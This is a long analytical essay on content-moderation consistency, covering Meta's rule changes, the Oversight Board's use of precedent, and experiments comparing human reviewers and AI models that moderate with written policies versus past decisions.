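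Willner estimated that moderators had already removed the photograph thousands of times. If so, they were making the same error consistently, and the company's checks were poorly suited to finding it. Facebook often sent the same post to several moderators and passed it to a supervisor if they disagreed, but they had little reason to disagree about a photograph of a naked child. Users at that time could not appeal the removal of a single post. Facebook had enforced detailed nudity rules for about seven years before it changed them over this photograph. It corrected the error in less than a day once a newspaper editor and a prime minister were involved.

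The exception that followed was much broader than the case that prompted it. In October 2016 Facebook said it would begin allowing more posts that people found newsworthy or important to the public interest, even if they broke other rules. Such an exception is easy to justify for a war photograph from 1972 but harder to justify for a candidate's speech. Employees were already protesting that month that posts by Donald Trump had stayed up despite breaking the rules on hate speech.

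Meta now weighs the public interest of a post against the risk of harm, and acknowledges that judging newsworthiness can be highly subjective. It says it does not presume that a politician's speech is newsworthy. It has also published how often it grants these allowances:

| Twelve months to June 1 | Allowances granted | For politicians' posts | Politicians' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 68 | 13 | 19% |
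| 2023 | 69 | 9 | 13% |
| 2024 | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| 2025 | 44 | 20 | 45% |

Politicians' share of the allowances more than doubled, mostly because Meta granted far fewer to everyone else, from 60 in the year to June 2023 to 18 in the next. The standard may have drifted, or different posts may have come up, perhaps because 2024 was a busy election year. We can't tell which from the totals without also knowing what Meta refused.

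Allowances are also very rare compared with the number of posts users report, which was more than a million a day around 2016. Each allowance requires a decision by Meta's content policy team, and most cover a single post. The closest thing in the system to a binding precedent is what Meta calls a "scaled" allowance, which can apply more widely, for instance to every use of a phrase. Meta granted only six of these in the latest year.

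### Emergency rules and automation

Facebook corrected its rules on nudity and violence only when somebody noticed a bad result and complained. Automated enforcement can keep a rule in force after the reason for it has disappeared, because the software applies whatever rule it was last given. In 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for face masks as an emergency measure because masks were scarce and sellers could exploit the shortage. Its automated systems kept blocking the advertisements after that reason had passed, whereas a moderator who remembered the shortage might have questioned the ban.

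In April 2020, platforms had fewer human moderators at work and were rapidly turning to automation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued that the new processes should be transparent, easy to appeal and temporary, and warned that emergency measures tend to outlast the emergency. In 2026, EFF concluded that automated moderation had indeed become a permanent part of how platforms govern speech.

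The pandemic probably doesn't fully explain Facebook's reliance on automated moderation. EFF itself recounts that Zuckerberg told the US Senate in 2018 that 99% of the Islamic State and Al Qaeda material Facebook removed had been flagged by AI before any person saw it. The company was already moving towards automation and might have reached the same point without an emergency. Automation also spares people from looking at horrific material, which is a reason to keep it regardless of the pandemic. EFF's argument is stronger on safeguards, since the company adopted the tools quickly because of a crisis and many of the protections critics asked for in 2020 are still missing.

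### The break of January 2025

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would loosen its rules and return to what he called its roots in free expression. The company replaced its fact-checking programme with notes written by users and dropped several restrictions on speech about immigration and gender. Blackwell adds that Meta moved its trust and safety teams from California to Texas and significantly reduced automated detection. A chief executive can therefore cut back even automation that looks permanent.

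Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, blamed "mission creep". He said the company had built up complex systems over time until it was censoring trivial posts and limiting legitimate political debate. This is close to drift, though not exactly the same, because staff had decided on each new restriction but nobody, if Kaplan is right, had decided on their combined effect.

In this reform, Zuckerberg and Kaplan rejected a whole set of restrictions at once, whereas earlier corrections had rested on one disputed photograph or made an exception for a particular kind of post. The reform was therefore much closer to overruling precedent than to distinguishing it. The revised hate speech policy, now called "hateful conduct", allows both insulting language and calls for exclusion in political or religious discussion of subjects such as transgender rights and immigration.

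Announcing a change gives critics something specific to respond to, and they responded quickly. EFF at first welcomed Meta's admission that automated moderation had caused many mistakes. It then learned that Meta had also revised the hateful conduct policy, and two days after the announcement it published a second post objecting that Meta was applying its new standard selectively, in particular by allowing more speech hostile to LGBTQ+ people. The announcement did not fully describe the changes, so EFF had to look at the rules themselves to find the one that concerned it most.

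Meta's 2025 revision changed many of the limits on what users could post, but it kept the practice of setting them through detailed definitions, lists of examples and exceptions. *Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) found that the public hate speech policy grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 300 in May 2018 and 1,600 by the end of 2024. Part of this growth came from publishing more of the rules, because moderators were already using a long internal rulebook in 2011. The 2025 revision cut the public policy to roughly 1,300 words, about four-fifths of its previous length. Meta also kept the newsworthiness allowance.

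Klonick told Radiolab (2025), an American radio programme, that the announcement was a major change in some ways but not in others. Fact-checking had always been small, she said, and often led to action only days after users had flagged a post. She thinks it matters more that American platforms have gradually moved, over about five years, towards TikTok's approach, which relies less on removing posts and more on choosing which ones to promote. Users can at least notice when a post disappears, but if the ranking system shows it to almost nobody, there may be no ruling to dispute and no exception to ask for. Klonick gave no figures, but her observation suggests that a dramatic break in the written rules can distract from a larger change in what people see.

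### Detailed rules and looser enforcement

Meta also said in January 2025 that it had begun asking large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for a second opinion on some posts before acting against them. Keydar and colleagues argue that this kind of enforcement fits poorly with the rulebook. Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, from standards, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. A rule settles most of the question in advance, whereas a standard leaves it to whoever judges the case. Facebook spent more than a decade turning standards into rules, and on this account language models bring back something that behaves like a standard.

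A simple filter removes any post containing a word on a list. Anyone can see why it acted, but it will delete a slur that members of a group use among themselves and miss the same slur with an altered spelling. Later systems learned from posts that people had labelled, so they could catch hostile messages that contained no banned word. A language model can take in far more of the context, and may respond differently to two posts because of small differences in tone or phrasing that no policy writer considered. Keydar and colleagues call the result "rules by the millions" because the model in effect applies a vast number of tiny rules that nobody wrote down or can inspect.

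The evidence is stronger for the first half of this contrast than for the second. Anyone can check that successive versions of the policy become longer and more specific. The claim about enforcement rests mainly on reasoning about how language models work, and the paper says only that AI enforcement "seems" to operate like a standard.

Willner expects language models to bring enforcement closer to the written rules. In the talk Iyer transcribed, he recommended giving the model the policy document with every post, so that it only has to read the rules and apply them. A change to the text could then take effect at once, without months of retraining, and the model could cite a clause to justify its decision. That would be an improvement on moderators who can't remember their reasons a day later. But the clause a model cites may not be what determined its answer, and even a 1,300-word policy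 leaves many posts that the model must decide some other way.

Willner later became head of trust and safety at OpenAI. His *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI* (2024), the talk that Iyer published, directly compares social media moderation with AI development. Developers steer a model partly through reinforcement learning, in which they collect examples of good responses and train the model to behave more like them. A person or another AI model first has to sort the good responses from the bad, and Willner argued that this raises the same classification problems as sorting posts. If his experienced colleagues at Facebook so often disagreed about what to report, people labelling a chatbot's answers may disagree as well, and the model will learn from whichever labels the company keeps. Willner's career and his comparison don't establish that OpenAI adopted any particular Facebook rule.

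## Has the Oversight Board's use of precedent made Meta's decisions more consistent?

In 2018, two years after the dispute over "The Terror of War", Facebook (now Meta) announced that it would set up an outside body to review some of its hardest decisions. This body, the Oversight Board, selected its first cases in October 2020. It publishes its reasons and treats its past rulings as precedents. But it hears only a tiny share of disputes, so it can make Meta more consistent only if its rulings also affect posts it never reviews.

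### Who decides, and what binds Meta

*From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, counted 21 members from around the world. Under the Board's charter (2023), members serve three-year terms. Trustees appoint them and may remove them for breaking the code of conduct, but not for how they decide cases. Meta funds the Board through a trust and cannot take back money it has already put in.

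Anyone who posted or reported something on Facebook, Instagram or Threads can appeal to the Board after exhausting Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear, and its charter directs it towards those with "the greatest potential to guide future decisions and policies". This criterion could favour typical cases, which would reduce the distortion Schauer attributes to unrepresentative ones. However, the Oversight Board's bylaws (2025) require Meta to refer cases that are significant and difficult, with strong arguments on both sides, and these are unlikely to be typical.

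A panel of five members decides a standard case. The Board's staff assign members at random where they can, include at least one from the region concerned, and keep the names secret. All the other members see the draft decision, and a majority of the Board can send the case to a new panel, so the Board can stop one panel from contradicting another.

The Board can order Meta to leave a post up, take it down or put it behind a warning screen. Meta must comply within seven days, unless doing so could break the law. Most rulings on standard cases also include recommendations, such as rewriting a rule or publishing data. Meta must respond to these publicly within sixty days but may reject them.

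### How far a ruling reaches

Under the charter, the Board's earlier decisions have "precedential value", and panels should view them as "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar. This is horizontal precedent, in Schauer's terms, and a fairly weak form of it, because a panel may depart from a ruling it finds persuasive. The Board notes on its case summaries that they have no precedential value, so only the full decision, with its reasons, counts as precedent.

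The clause on precedent applies to the Board's own decisions. It does not require Meta's moderators to reason from the Board's rulings, as a lower court reasons from a higher court's. The bylaws commit Meta only to being "informed by" the rulings when it refines its policies in similar contexts.

A ruling can directly affect other posts only when Meta finds "identical content with parallel context" on its platforms. If the Board orders Meta to remove a racist cartoon, for example, Meta should consider removing copies that other users posted to make the same point. A newspaper's copy in an article about the ruling presumably has a different context, and a redrawn version is not identical. Even when both conditions hold, Meta acts only if it decides that it has the technical and operational capacity. The provision covers content that "remains" on the platform, so an order to restore a post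 does not clearly extend to copies that Meta has already deleted.

Meta's software for finding copies can spread a wrong decision as efficiently as a right one. Meta keeps banks of images and videos that reviewers have judged to break its rules, and the software can remove further copies automatically. In 2022 the Board dealt with a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer had wrongly added to a bank. The mistake worked as a precedent because the software could not tell it from a correct decision. The Board urged Meta to re-examine banked items when many users successfully appealed their removal, and the Board reports that Meta set up a team and a detection system to catch such errors sooner. This recommendation could correct many more decisions than the order about the cartoon, but it did not bind Meta.

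### Three rulings on accusing a whole group of crimes

The Oversight Board's decisions on statements that call migrants or people of a certain nationality criminals show how a line of rulings can survive a change in the rules it was based on. The Board decided three cases together in *Criminal Allegations Based on Nationality* (September 2024). One user had written that "all Israelis are criminals" and another that "all Indians" are rapists. A majority agreed with Meta that both comments attacked people for their nationality and had to stay down.

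The third post, in Arabic, called Russians and Americans criminals but said Americans were more honourable because they admit their crimes. The Board distinguished this post because it compared two world powers and was most plausibly about their governments, and ordered Meta to restore it. The Board also recommended a general exception for accusations that implicitly refer to a state, for instance because they concern soldiers or war crimes.

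When Meta loosened its hate speech policy in January 2025, it kept its ban on accusing protected groups or migrants of serious crimes, such as sexual violence. But it moved accusations of lesser crimes into a part of the policy that does not protect migrants, so a user may now write that most migrants are thieves.

The Board next ruled in this area that April, in *Criticism of EU Migration Policies and Immigrants* (2025). A German page had posted an image saying that the country needed no more "gang rape specialists". Meta left it up because its internal guidance told moderators to allow an accusation if they could not tell whether it referred to more than half of the group. A majority of the Board thought the post plainly referred to immigrants in general, since it contained no qualifying word such as "some", and ordered Meta to remove it. The majority also recommended reversing the presumption,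 so that users would have to make clear that they meant fewer than half. A minority objected that the post did not accuse all or most immigrants and that the change would place an undue burden on users.

This result fits the 2024 decision on the comment about Indians, although that case concerned nationality and this one immigration status. It fits less obviously with the decision on Russians and Americans, because that post also lacked the word "some". The two can be reconciled because "immigrants" cannot stand for a government, and people do not usually attribute gang rape to a state's policy.

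The Board checked the German post against both the old rules and the new ones and reached the same answer, because Meta had kept the ban on accusations of serious crime. But Meta had removed migrants' protection against accusations of lesser crimes, without the Board overruling or distinguishing any earlier decision. The Board interprets Meta's policies, so Meta can remove the basis for a ruling by editing the policy.

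In September 2026 the Oversight Board applied similar reasoning in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*. The fake video, apparently made with AI, showed a Scottish councillor saying that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". Meta argued that this accused only some refugees. A majority of the Board found that it accused refugees as a group and ordered Meta to remove the video. A minority thought the video attacked the politician's supposed views instead.

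The majority therefore took much the same position in 2025 and 2026, while Meta again favoured the narrower reading of an ambiguous accusation. The user posted the video in November 2025, seven months after the ruling on the German post. Two people reported it, including the councillor, and both appealed when it stayed up. Nobody at Meta looked at it until the Board raised the case, so no moderator could have applied the earlier ruling before then.

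### What the published figures measure

The Board and Meta publish more about recommendations than about rulings. The Oversight Board says in its five-year review that Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The Board's home page, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024), lists 60% of "250+" recommendations as implemented or in progress, and the smaller total suggests an older count. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives 80% of 326, but this counts recommendations that Meta has committed to implement or to assess for feasibility, and Meta could still decide against those it is assessing.

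Meta's detailed appendix for the second half of 2025 lists 30 recommendations on enforcement, of which 7 were complete, 13 were in progress, 9 were long-term projects and 1 would receive no further updates. The list may leave out recommendations that Meta had finished earlier, so 7 out of 30 is not an overall completion rate.

The five-year review does not give the total number of rulings or the share in which the Board reversed Meta. For a rough sense of scale, the case numbers for 2026 in the Oversight Board's online list, *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, had reached at least 31, and the Board decided several of those cases in groups. By comparison, Meta received more than seven million appeals in February 2024 alone from people whose posts it had removed under its hate speech rules. A reversal rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because the Board picks cases for their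 importance. A high rate could mean that Meta is often wrong or that the Board is good at choosing cases in which Meta was wrong.

Users of Facebook and Instagram produce hundreds of billions of posts and other items each quarter, and Meta reports that it wrongly removes fewer than 0.1% of them. For 200 billion items, that could mean almost 200 million wrongful removals. The percentage is also a poor measure of how reliable removals are, because Meta divides by everything people post, most of which nobody would think of removing. If Meta removed 0.2% of all items, nearly half of those removals could be mistakes and the figure would still be under 0.1%. The figure also excludes harmful posts that Meta wrongly leaves up, such as the German image and the fake video.

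None of these figures measures consistency directly. A researcher could measure it by collecting matching posts from before and after a ruling and comparing how often Meta treated them the same way in each period. The comparison would also need a similar set of posts that the ruling did not affect, in case Meta's enforcement was changing for other reasons. The Board's panels can ask Meta for posts similar to the one under review, but Meta may decline if it considers them unnecessary for the decision.

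The Board has some evidence that its advice changes what people see. After Meta accepted the Board's view that an Iranian protest slogan against Ali Khamenei was political rhetoric and not a death threat, Instagram posts containing the slogan rose by 29% across the same set of accounts. Fewer removals probably explain part of this increase, but people may also have used the slogan more.

*H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta's account of its work with the Board, gives a better indication of equal treatment. The Board had pressed Meta to tell users when it restricted their posts after a government reported them for breaking local law. Turner reports that the share of such cases in which Meta notifies the user is now approaching 100%. Nearly all these users therefore get the same notice, but this doesn't show that Meta treats their posts alike.

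The Board itself is not satisfied with Meta's consistency. In October 2026, IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reported that the Board had called on Meta to enforce its rules more consistently during elections. Meta had wrongly acted against an Instagram account of the American "No Kings" protest movement and had restricted advertising accounts linked to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The Board thought Meta's existing safeguards should have caught the "No Kings" error.

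### Should anyone want consistency in each case?

Some legal scholars think a company that handles as many posts as Meta does should not aim for consistency between individual decisions. Rebecca Tushnet argues this in Verfassungsblog's *A Hobgoblin Comes for Internet Regulation* (2024), partly in response to a Florida law that required platforms to apply their standards consistently and let users claim up to $100,000 in damages for each violation. She draws on Evelyn Douek, who has argued for looking at the whole moderation system and not only the individual decisions that people happen to notice.

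Tushnet argues that no rule can both specify in advance what users may post and treat posts that do the same harm alike, because people communicate in too many ways and keep inventing more. An outsider may be unable to tell a post that encourages people to eat laundry capsules from one that mocks the idea. Appeals may make decisions less consistent, since some groups are more willing to appeal than others. When an appeal changes a policy, the company may not review posts it removed earlier.

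Tushnet compares moderation with the American trademark office, where hundreds of examiners handle hundreds of thousands of applications a year. An applicant cannot win by showing that an examiner treated a similar application differently. Schools likewise train and evaluate teachers without expecting any two to give an essay the same grade. Tushnet thinks platforms should correct obvious errors, but should be judged mainly by their error rates and by whether the errors fall more heavily on particular groups.

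This is a strong argument against judging Meta by a handful of mismatched decisions, especially when the posts are borderline. But someone has to decide which outcomes are errors before anyone can measure an error rate. Under Meta's guidance, leaving up the "gang rape specialists" post was correct. If moderators had left up a thousand posts like it, an audit based on that guidance would have found no mistakes, while the Board's majority would have considered every decision wrong. Better statistics can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what the rule means. A reasoned ruling at least records both readings.

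Having to explain a decision can also reveal an error that repeated reviews have missed. In the Knin cartoon case, Meta kept up a post that users had reported more than 390 times. When the Oversight Board selected the case, Meta reviewed the post again and still found nothing wrong. According to the Board, Meta recognised that the cartoon broke its hate speech policy only while preparing to explain its decision.

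The Board found a different kind of hidden error when it compared two AI-made or AI-altered nude images, one resembling an Indian public figure and the other an American one. According to the Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, Meta had added the American image to a bank of images to be removed automatically because news outlets had reported on it. They had not reported on the Indian image, and Meta added it only after the Board asked why it was missing. Because Meta relied on the press, people whom journalists ignored got less protection. A low overall error rate would not have revealed this, but the breakdown by group that Tushnet wants might have.

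Cases like these can prove that a fault exists but not how common it is. After reversing Meta's removal of several American posts about abortion, the Board asked the company to publish regular data on how accurately it enforces its rules against threats and incitement. Meta has not provided the data, so outsiders can't tell whether those removals were isolated mistakes. In its 2024 decision, the Board also asked for Meta's internal audits of hate speech enforcement, in a form that allows comparison between languages. The Board is using individual cases to ask for much of the evidence that Tushnet considers more important.

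### Authority on loan from Meta

The Board's powers are fairly secure on paper. Meta cannot amend the charter without the approval of a majority of both the Board and the individual trustees, and it cannot remove any of the Board's existing powers from the bylaws' section on Meta's duties without the consent of two-thirds of the Board. The Board's future income is less secure. Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026) reported that the Board has money to operate through 2028, and the bylaws let Meta decide what to contribute after that.

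The Board says Meta "assumed voluntarily" its obligations, and no other social media company has done the same. In October 2026, the Board extended its case for independent oversight to AI developers in an open letter, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026).

Critics doubt how much the arrangement has achieved, even though Meta has kept to it. Geo News' *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results* quotes Jan Penfrat, a digital rights campaigner in Brussels, who thinks moderation on Meta's platforms has got worse since the Board began. The Board may still have helped, since moderation might have got even worse without it. But Penfrat's view suggests that Meta can honour every binding ruling while its wider policy moves in a direction the Board opposes.

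Meta announced its January 2025 changes without publishing any assessment of their effect on human rights, and the Board could only object afterwards. The Board was in a similar position in September 2026, when The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reported that Meta was testing user-written notes in 16 Latin American countries as a possible replacement for professional fact-checkers. The Board warned that the notes were not an adequate substitute and might cause real-world harm. Meta can go ahead anyway, because the Board's binding power covers decisions about particular posts, not the choice to end a fact-checking programme.

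## Do reviewers and AI models decide more consistently when shown past decisions?

Outsiders can't rerun Meta's decisions to see what difference a precedent made. Experimenters can approximate this by giving people or AI models similar cases with and without past decisions and comparing the answers. But most experimenters count a decision as "accurate" when it matches what some group of people decided about the same case, so a reviewer who repeats that group's mistakes is counted as accurate.

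### How standards move when nothing fixes them

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested how people classify things when they can rely only on their own sense of a category. They showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots each, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. Some students saw a steady mix, with half the dots from the blue end of the range. For the others, the blue share began to fall after 200 dots and ended at 6%. By the end, these students called dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the students with the steady mix hardly changed.

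Nobody can say which answers were right, because purple has no exact boundary. The students were unintentionally inconsistent with their own earlier answers.

In another of the seven experiments, which was closer to a reviewer's job, 84 students played members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short proposals. The experimenters had used separate raters' scores to sort the proposals into ethical, ambiguous and unethical. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would cause itching. For some of the students, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. By the end, these students rejected ambiguous proposals more often than they had at the start. Reviewers in the phone-scam example might similarly start to treat warnings as scams once real scams became rare.

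The shift was hard to prevent. It occurred even when the experimenters told students that blue dots would become less common. In a further experiment, they asked some students to answer the same way if they saw a dot again, and offered some of these students a chance at a $10 bonus for consistency. Levari and colleagues measure the shift with a coefficient that does not translate simply into percentages but can be compared between groups in the same experiment. It was 22.0 for students with no special instructions, 27.8 for those only asked to be consistent, and 15.3 for those who also had a chance at the bonus. The bonus therefore went with a shift about 30% smaller than that of students with no special instructions, while asking alone did not reduce it.

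When blue dots became more common, the effect reversed and students called fewer dots blue. If moderators behave the same way, they will become more lenient during a wave of abuse, when users most need protection.

These were small experiments on students, but the basic result has held up when people get no feedback. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot task online and analysed data from 51 people. Without feedback, people again widened the category "blue" as blue dots became rare. When the computer told people after each answer whether they were right, they narrowed the category and missed more of the blue dots. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice themselves saying "blue" less often and compensate, whereas people with feedback notice that more of their mistakes come from wrongly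 calling dots blue.

Moderators often get no feedback, so they are probably more like the participants who got none. But feedback also shifted the standard, in the opposite direction. It made people's judgments more alike because everyone was learning a dividing line that the experimenters had chosen. That line was arbitrary, so people came to agree even though there was no correct answer.

A very simple AI model also moved in the opposite direction from people who received no feedback. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network on a sequence in which one of two categories became rare halfway through. When they tested it on a similarly uneven mix, it recognised essentially all of the common items but only 61% of the rare ones. The network had learned from correct labels, so it is more like the people who received feedback. It is far too small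 to tell us much about a modern language model, but if larger systems behave this way, a filter that a company retrains on recent posts could become more lenient about a rare kind of abuse while the human reviewers beside it become stricter.

Albrecht and Spektor also note that people do not always show the effect. Later experiments found it in judgments of women's body size but not men's.

People's standards can also change from one case to the next. Levari and colleagues cite *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), in which Chen, Moskowitz and Shue found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires were less likely to make a decision if they had just made the same one. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that after a run of one outcome, the other is due. A judge who has just granted asylum may therefore be a little less willing to grant it to the next applicant,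 regardless of the merits, which is the opposite of following precedent.

### Letting past cases vote

If asking people to be consistent isn't enough, a company could show them the earlier decisions. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) built a system that does this and compared it with the usual method of giving reviewers written rules.

Suppose a moderator has to decide whether to keep a comment. The software represents every comment as a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that comments with similar meanings are close together. It retrieves the fifteen past comments closest to the new one, and what moderators decided about each. The moderator marks the ones she considers precedents and sets aside, or distinguishes, the rest. The software then takes the most common outcome among the precedents she marked. If she marks seven and five of those were removed, the decision is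 to remove the new comment. If there is a tie, the software uses the outcome of the closest precedent.

Chen and Zhang call these precedents binding because the reviewer's own opinion of the new comment has no direct effect on the outcome. In one respect the precedents are more binding than those in Horty's model, because a reviewer can't avoid them by distinguishing them all. If she marks none of the fifteen, the closest one still determines the outcome. She also doesn't have to explain why a case applies.

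In the automated version, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, replaced the reviewer. It labeled each past case as relevant or not, one at a time, and the software counted the votes as before.

The tests covered two kinds of decision. In the first, 35 Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments from forums they frequented: r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In the second, two groups totaling 60 people on a survey site rated how toxic social media posts were, from 1 to 5. One group had only seen toxic posts online, while the other had also been a target of them. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, people and GPT-4 Turbo matched the group's actual decisions or average ratings when they used past cases instead of written rules.

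| Group | Gain for people | Gain for GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Had seen toxic posts, never a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |

These gains are large, but some rest on little data. The result for people on r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments. The comparison may also have favoured cases over rules. Both toxicity groups got the same written rules, but each group's past ratings were its own, so only the cases could show how that group differed from other people. The Reddit rules were the forums' published guidelines, and moderators often rely on unwritten norms.

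Matching the record also doesn't guarantee that reviewers agree with each other. Two people who each match it on 80% of comments could disagree with each other on as many as 40%, if their mismatches fall on different comments. And the experiment couldn't show whether old decisions remain a good guide as standards change, because Chen and Zhang picked the precedents and the test cases at random from the same collection, so a precedent might have been more recent than the comment it helped to decide.

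At the end of each case, after reviewers had marked their precedents, Chen and Zhang asked them what they would decide if they were free to choose. In the four groups where the binding vote had helped, these free decisions were not significantly better than decisions made with written rules. The gain came from having to follow relevant precedents rather than just seeing them. A company that gives its reviewers a searchable case library but lets them decide as they like may therefore see little improvement.

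On r/AmItheAsshole the pattern was reversed. The binding vote gave no significant gain, but reviewers who read the past cases and then decided freely matched the record 20 percentage points more often than reviewers with written rules. Chen and Zhang suspect that the forum's leniency explains the difference. Its moderators tended to leave ambiguous comments up, such as those about stories that might be invented, so there may have been less for precedents to clarify. Chen and Zhang didn't test this explanation, and it doesn't obviously account for why reviewers who decided freely did better.

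They also estimated what would have happened with fewer retrieved cases. With only one or three, the results were erratic. In most groups, the results stopped improving after a certain number of cases, which varied from about three to ten or more. A company couldn't easily find the right number for a new kind of decision, because it would already need to know the correct answers.

### A written policy or a set of examples

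The written rules in those tests were fairly thin. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (September 2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues gave AI models a much fuller policy and found that it worked about as well as examples. They used 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Two of the researchers independently labelled each post under Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled the remaining disagreements. Agreement between the first two was high for this kind of work, with a kappa of 0.81.

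One set of models received instructions. The fullest version was about 3,000 words long and contained a definition of each label, Bluesky's general principles, and detailed rules on what each label covers. The other set received past decisions by Bluesky's own moderation system, ten for each label, and ten harmless posts.

Majumdar and colleagues score the models with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really break the rules) and recall (the share of rule-breaking posts that the model flags):

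F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a random sample of posts, Google's Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full policy (precision 0.55, recall 0.67) and 0.59 with examples. That difference is not meaningful, because only about 27 posts in the sample broke the rules. Bluesky's deployed system had an F1 of only 0.22, because it missed nearly nine in ten of the posts that the researchers considered violations.

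Examples roughly tripled the cost of using the leading commercial models and made Google's openly available Gemma 4 take more than six times as long per post. Instructions helped the weaker models more reliably than examples did. The detailed rules mattered most, mainly because they stopped models from flagging harmless posts.

The examples were also at a disadvantage in this test because they recorded Bluesky's decisions, while the answer key used the researchers' own judgments. About a sixth of the posts that Bluesky had labelled were harmless in the researchers' view, so a model that faithfully followed Bluesky's precedents would lose marks.

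The choice of examples made a large difference. Majumdar and colleagues tried random examples, typical examples of each label, and the past violations most similar to the post under review. The typical examples worked best. When shown the most similar violations, which are what a lawyer would look for, models did badly and flagged far too many posts, often as rude.

This seems to contradict Chen and Zhang, who also retrieved the most similar cases. The results probably differ because Chen and Zhang's library contained comments that moderators had kept as well as ones they had removed. In the Bluesky test, all the closely matched examples were violations, and the ten harmless posts came from a general collection of posts by verified organisations. A reviewer ruling on a warning about phone scams would probably remove it if she had seen only scam messages that colleagues had removed, plus a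 few posts from a university press office. A useful case library needs to include decisions to allow content, especially in borderline cases, but companies have more reason to keep records of what they remove.

### When one model replaces another

Two models can apply the same written policy differently. Majumdar and colleagues gave the same full policy to Gemma 4 and to Qwen 3.5, an openly available model from Alibaba. On posts that Bluesky had already moderated, the two models usually, but not always, chose the same label, with an agreement score of 0.78 on a scale similar to kappa.

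When the models disagreed, Qwen often applied the label for pornography to images that Gemma labelled as merely sexual, or as sexual drawings. Gemma often labelled posts rude that Qwen labelled acceptable. Gemma classed one crude insult involving Christ as intolerance towards Christians, while Qwen classed it as bad language. When the researchers asked both models to cite the parts of the policy that supported their decisions, the models mostly cited similar rules where they agreed and different ones where they disagreed. For example, on rude posts, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. Each model cited about half of the policy's 177 rules.

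This comparison tested two models side by side, but it suggests what could happen when a company replaces one with the other. If a company switched from Gemma to Qwen, more rude posts would stay up and more images would get the strictest sexual label, even though the policy hadn't changed. That would be drift, and it could happen as soon as the company made the switch. Successive versions of one company's model might differ less than these two do.

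It is hard to say which model decided better. Two of the researchers independently judged which decision was better in each disagreement, and their kappa was only 0.27. For images that Gemma labeled sexual and Qwen labeled pornographic, they preferred Gemma's label 89% of the time. For posts that only Gemma labeled rude, they agreed on the better decision just 40% of the time. The models' high agreement on the whole collection came mostly from easy posts.

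It is also unclear whether examples would keep the standard steadier than a written policy when the model changes. Gemma and Gemini had an agreement score of 0.82 on the same set of posts when they worked from typical examples, but they are a different pair of models, and both come from Google. Before switching models, a company can check by running the old and new ones on the same stored cases and having people review the cases where the answers differ.

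### Rules and precedents in System One models

A System One model reads ordinary text and instructions as a chatbot does, but directly returns a choice from a list, a probability or a score. A chatbot writes its answer a word at a time, which is slow and can be awkward for software to interpret. The name "System One" refers to the psychological idea of fast, unreflective thinking. Mazzoni and Failla (October 2026) tested two of these models, Jev and Laya, in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*.

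Their design separates the effect of precedents from the effect of rules better than the earlier studies do. In the main comparison, the model always gets every rule and the same list of possible answers. The only difference is whether it also gets the five most similar past cases and their outcomes. An answer is correct if it identifies the rule that the post broke, or identifies that the post broke none. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

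| Test | Jev, rules only | Jev, rules and precedents | Laya, rules only | Laya, rules and precedents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six large Reddit communities | 52.7 | 65.1 | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| Wider range of Reddit communities | 48.4 | 53.6 | 35.8 | 37.1 |
| Facebook's hate speech policy | 29.4 | 51.6 | 6.2 | 15.5 |

Precedents clearly helped Jev. They helped most with Facebook's policy, where the model had to choose among 41 categories of hate speech and similar cases could show where one category ends and the next begins. They helped Laya much less, and in the large Reddit communities they made it slightly worse.

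The scores are less impressive than they look, because half the comments in the Reddit tests broke no rule. A model that labelled every comment "no rule broken" would score 50%, and Jev scored barely more than that on the wider test, even with precedents. It was still far more useful than a model that never flags a violation, since it identified the right rule for 44% of the violations with precedents and 35% without.

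For the same reason, a moderator can score higher while getting worse at naming the rule that was broken. When Mazzoni and Failla gave Jev the precedents without the written rules, and let it choose only among rules broken in those precedents, its score on the wider test rose to 58.3%. It gained points by deciding more often that there was no violation, but it now named the right rule for only 27% of violations.

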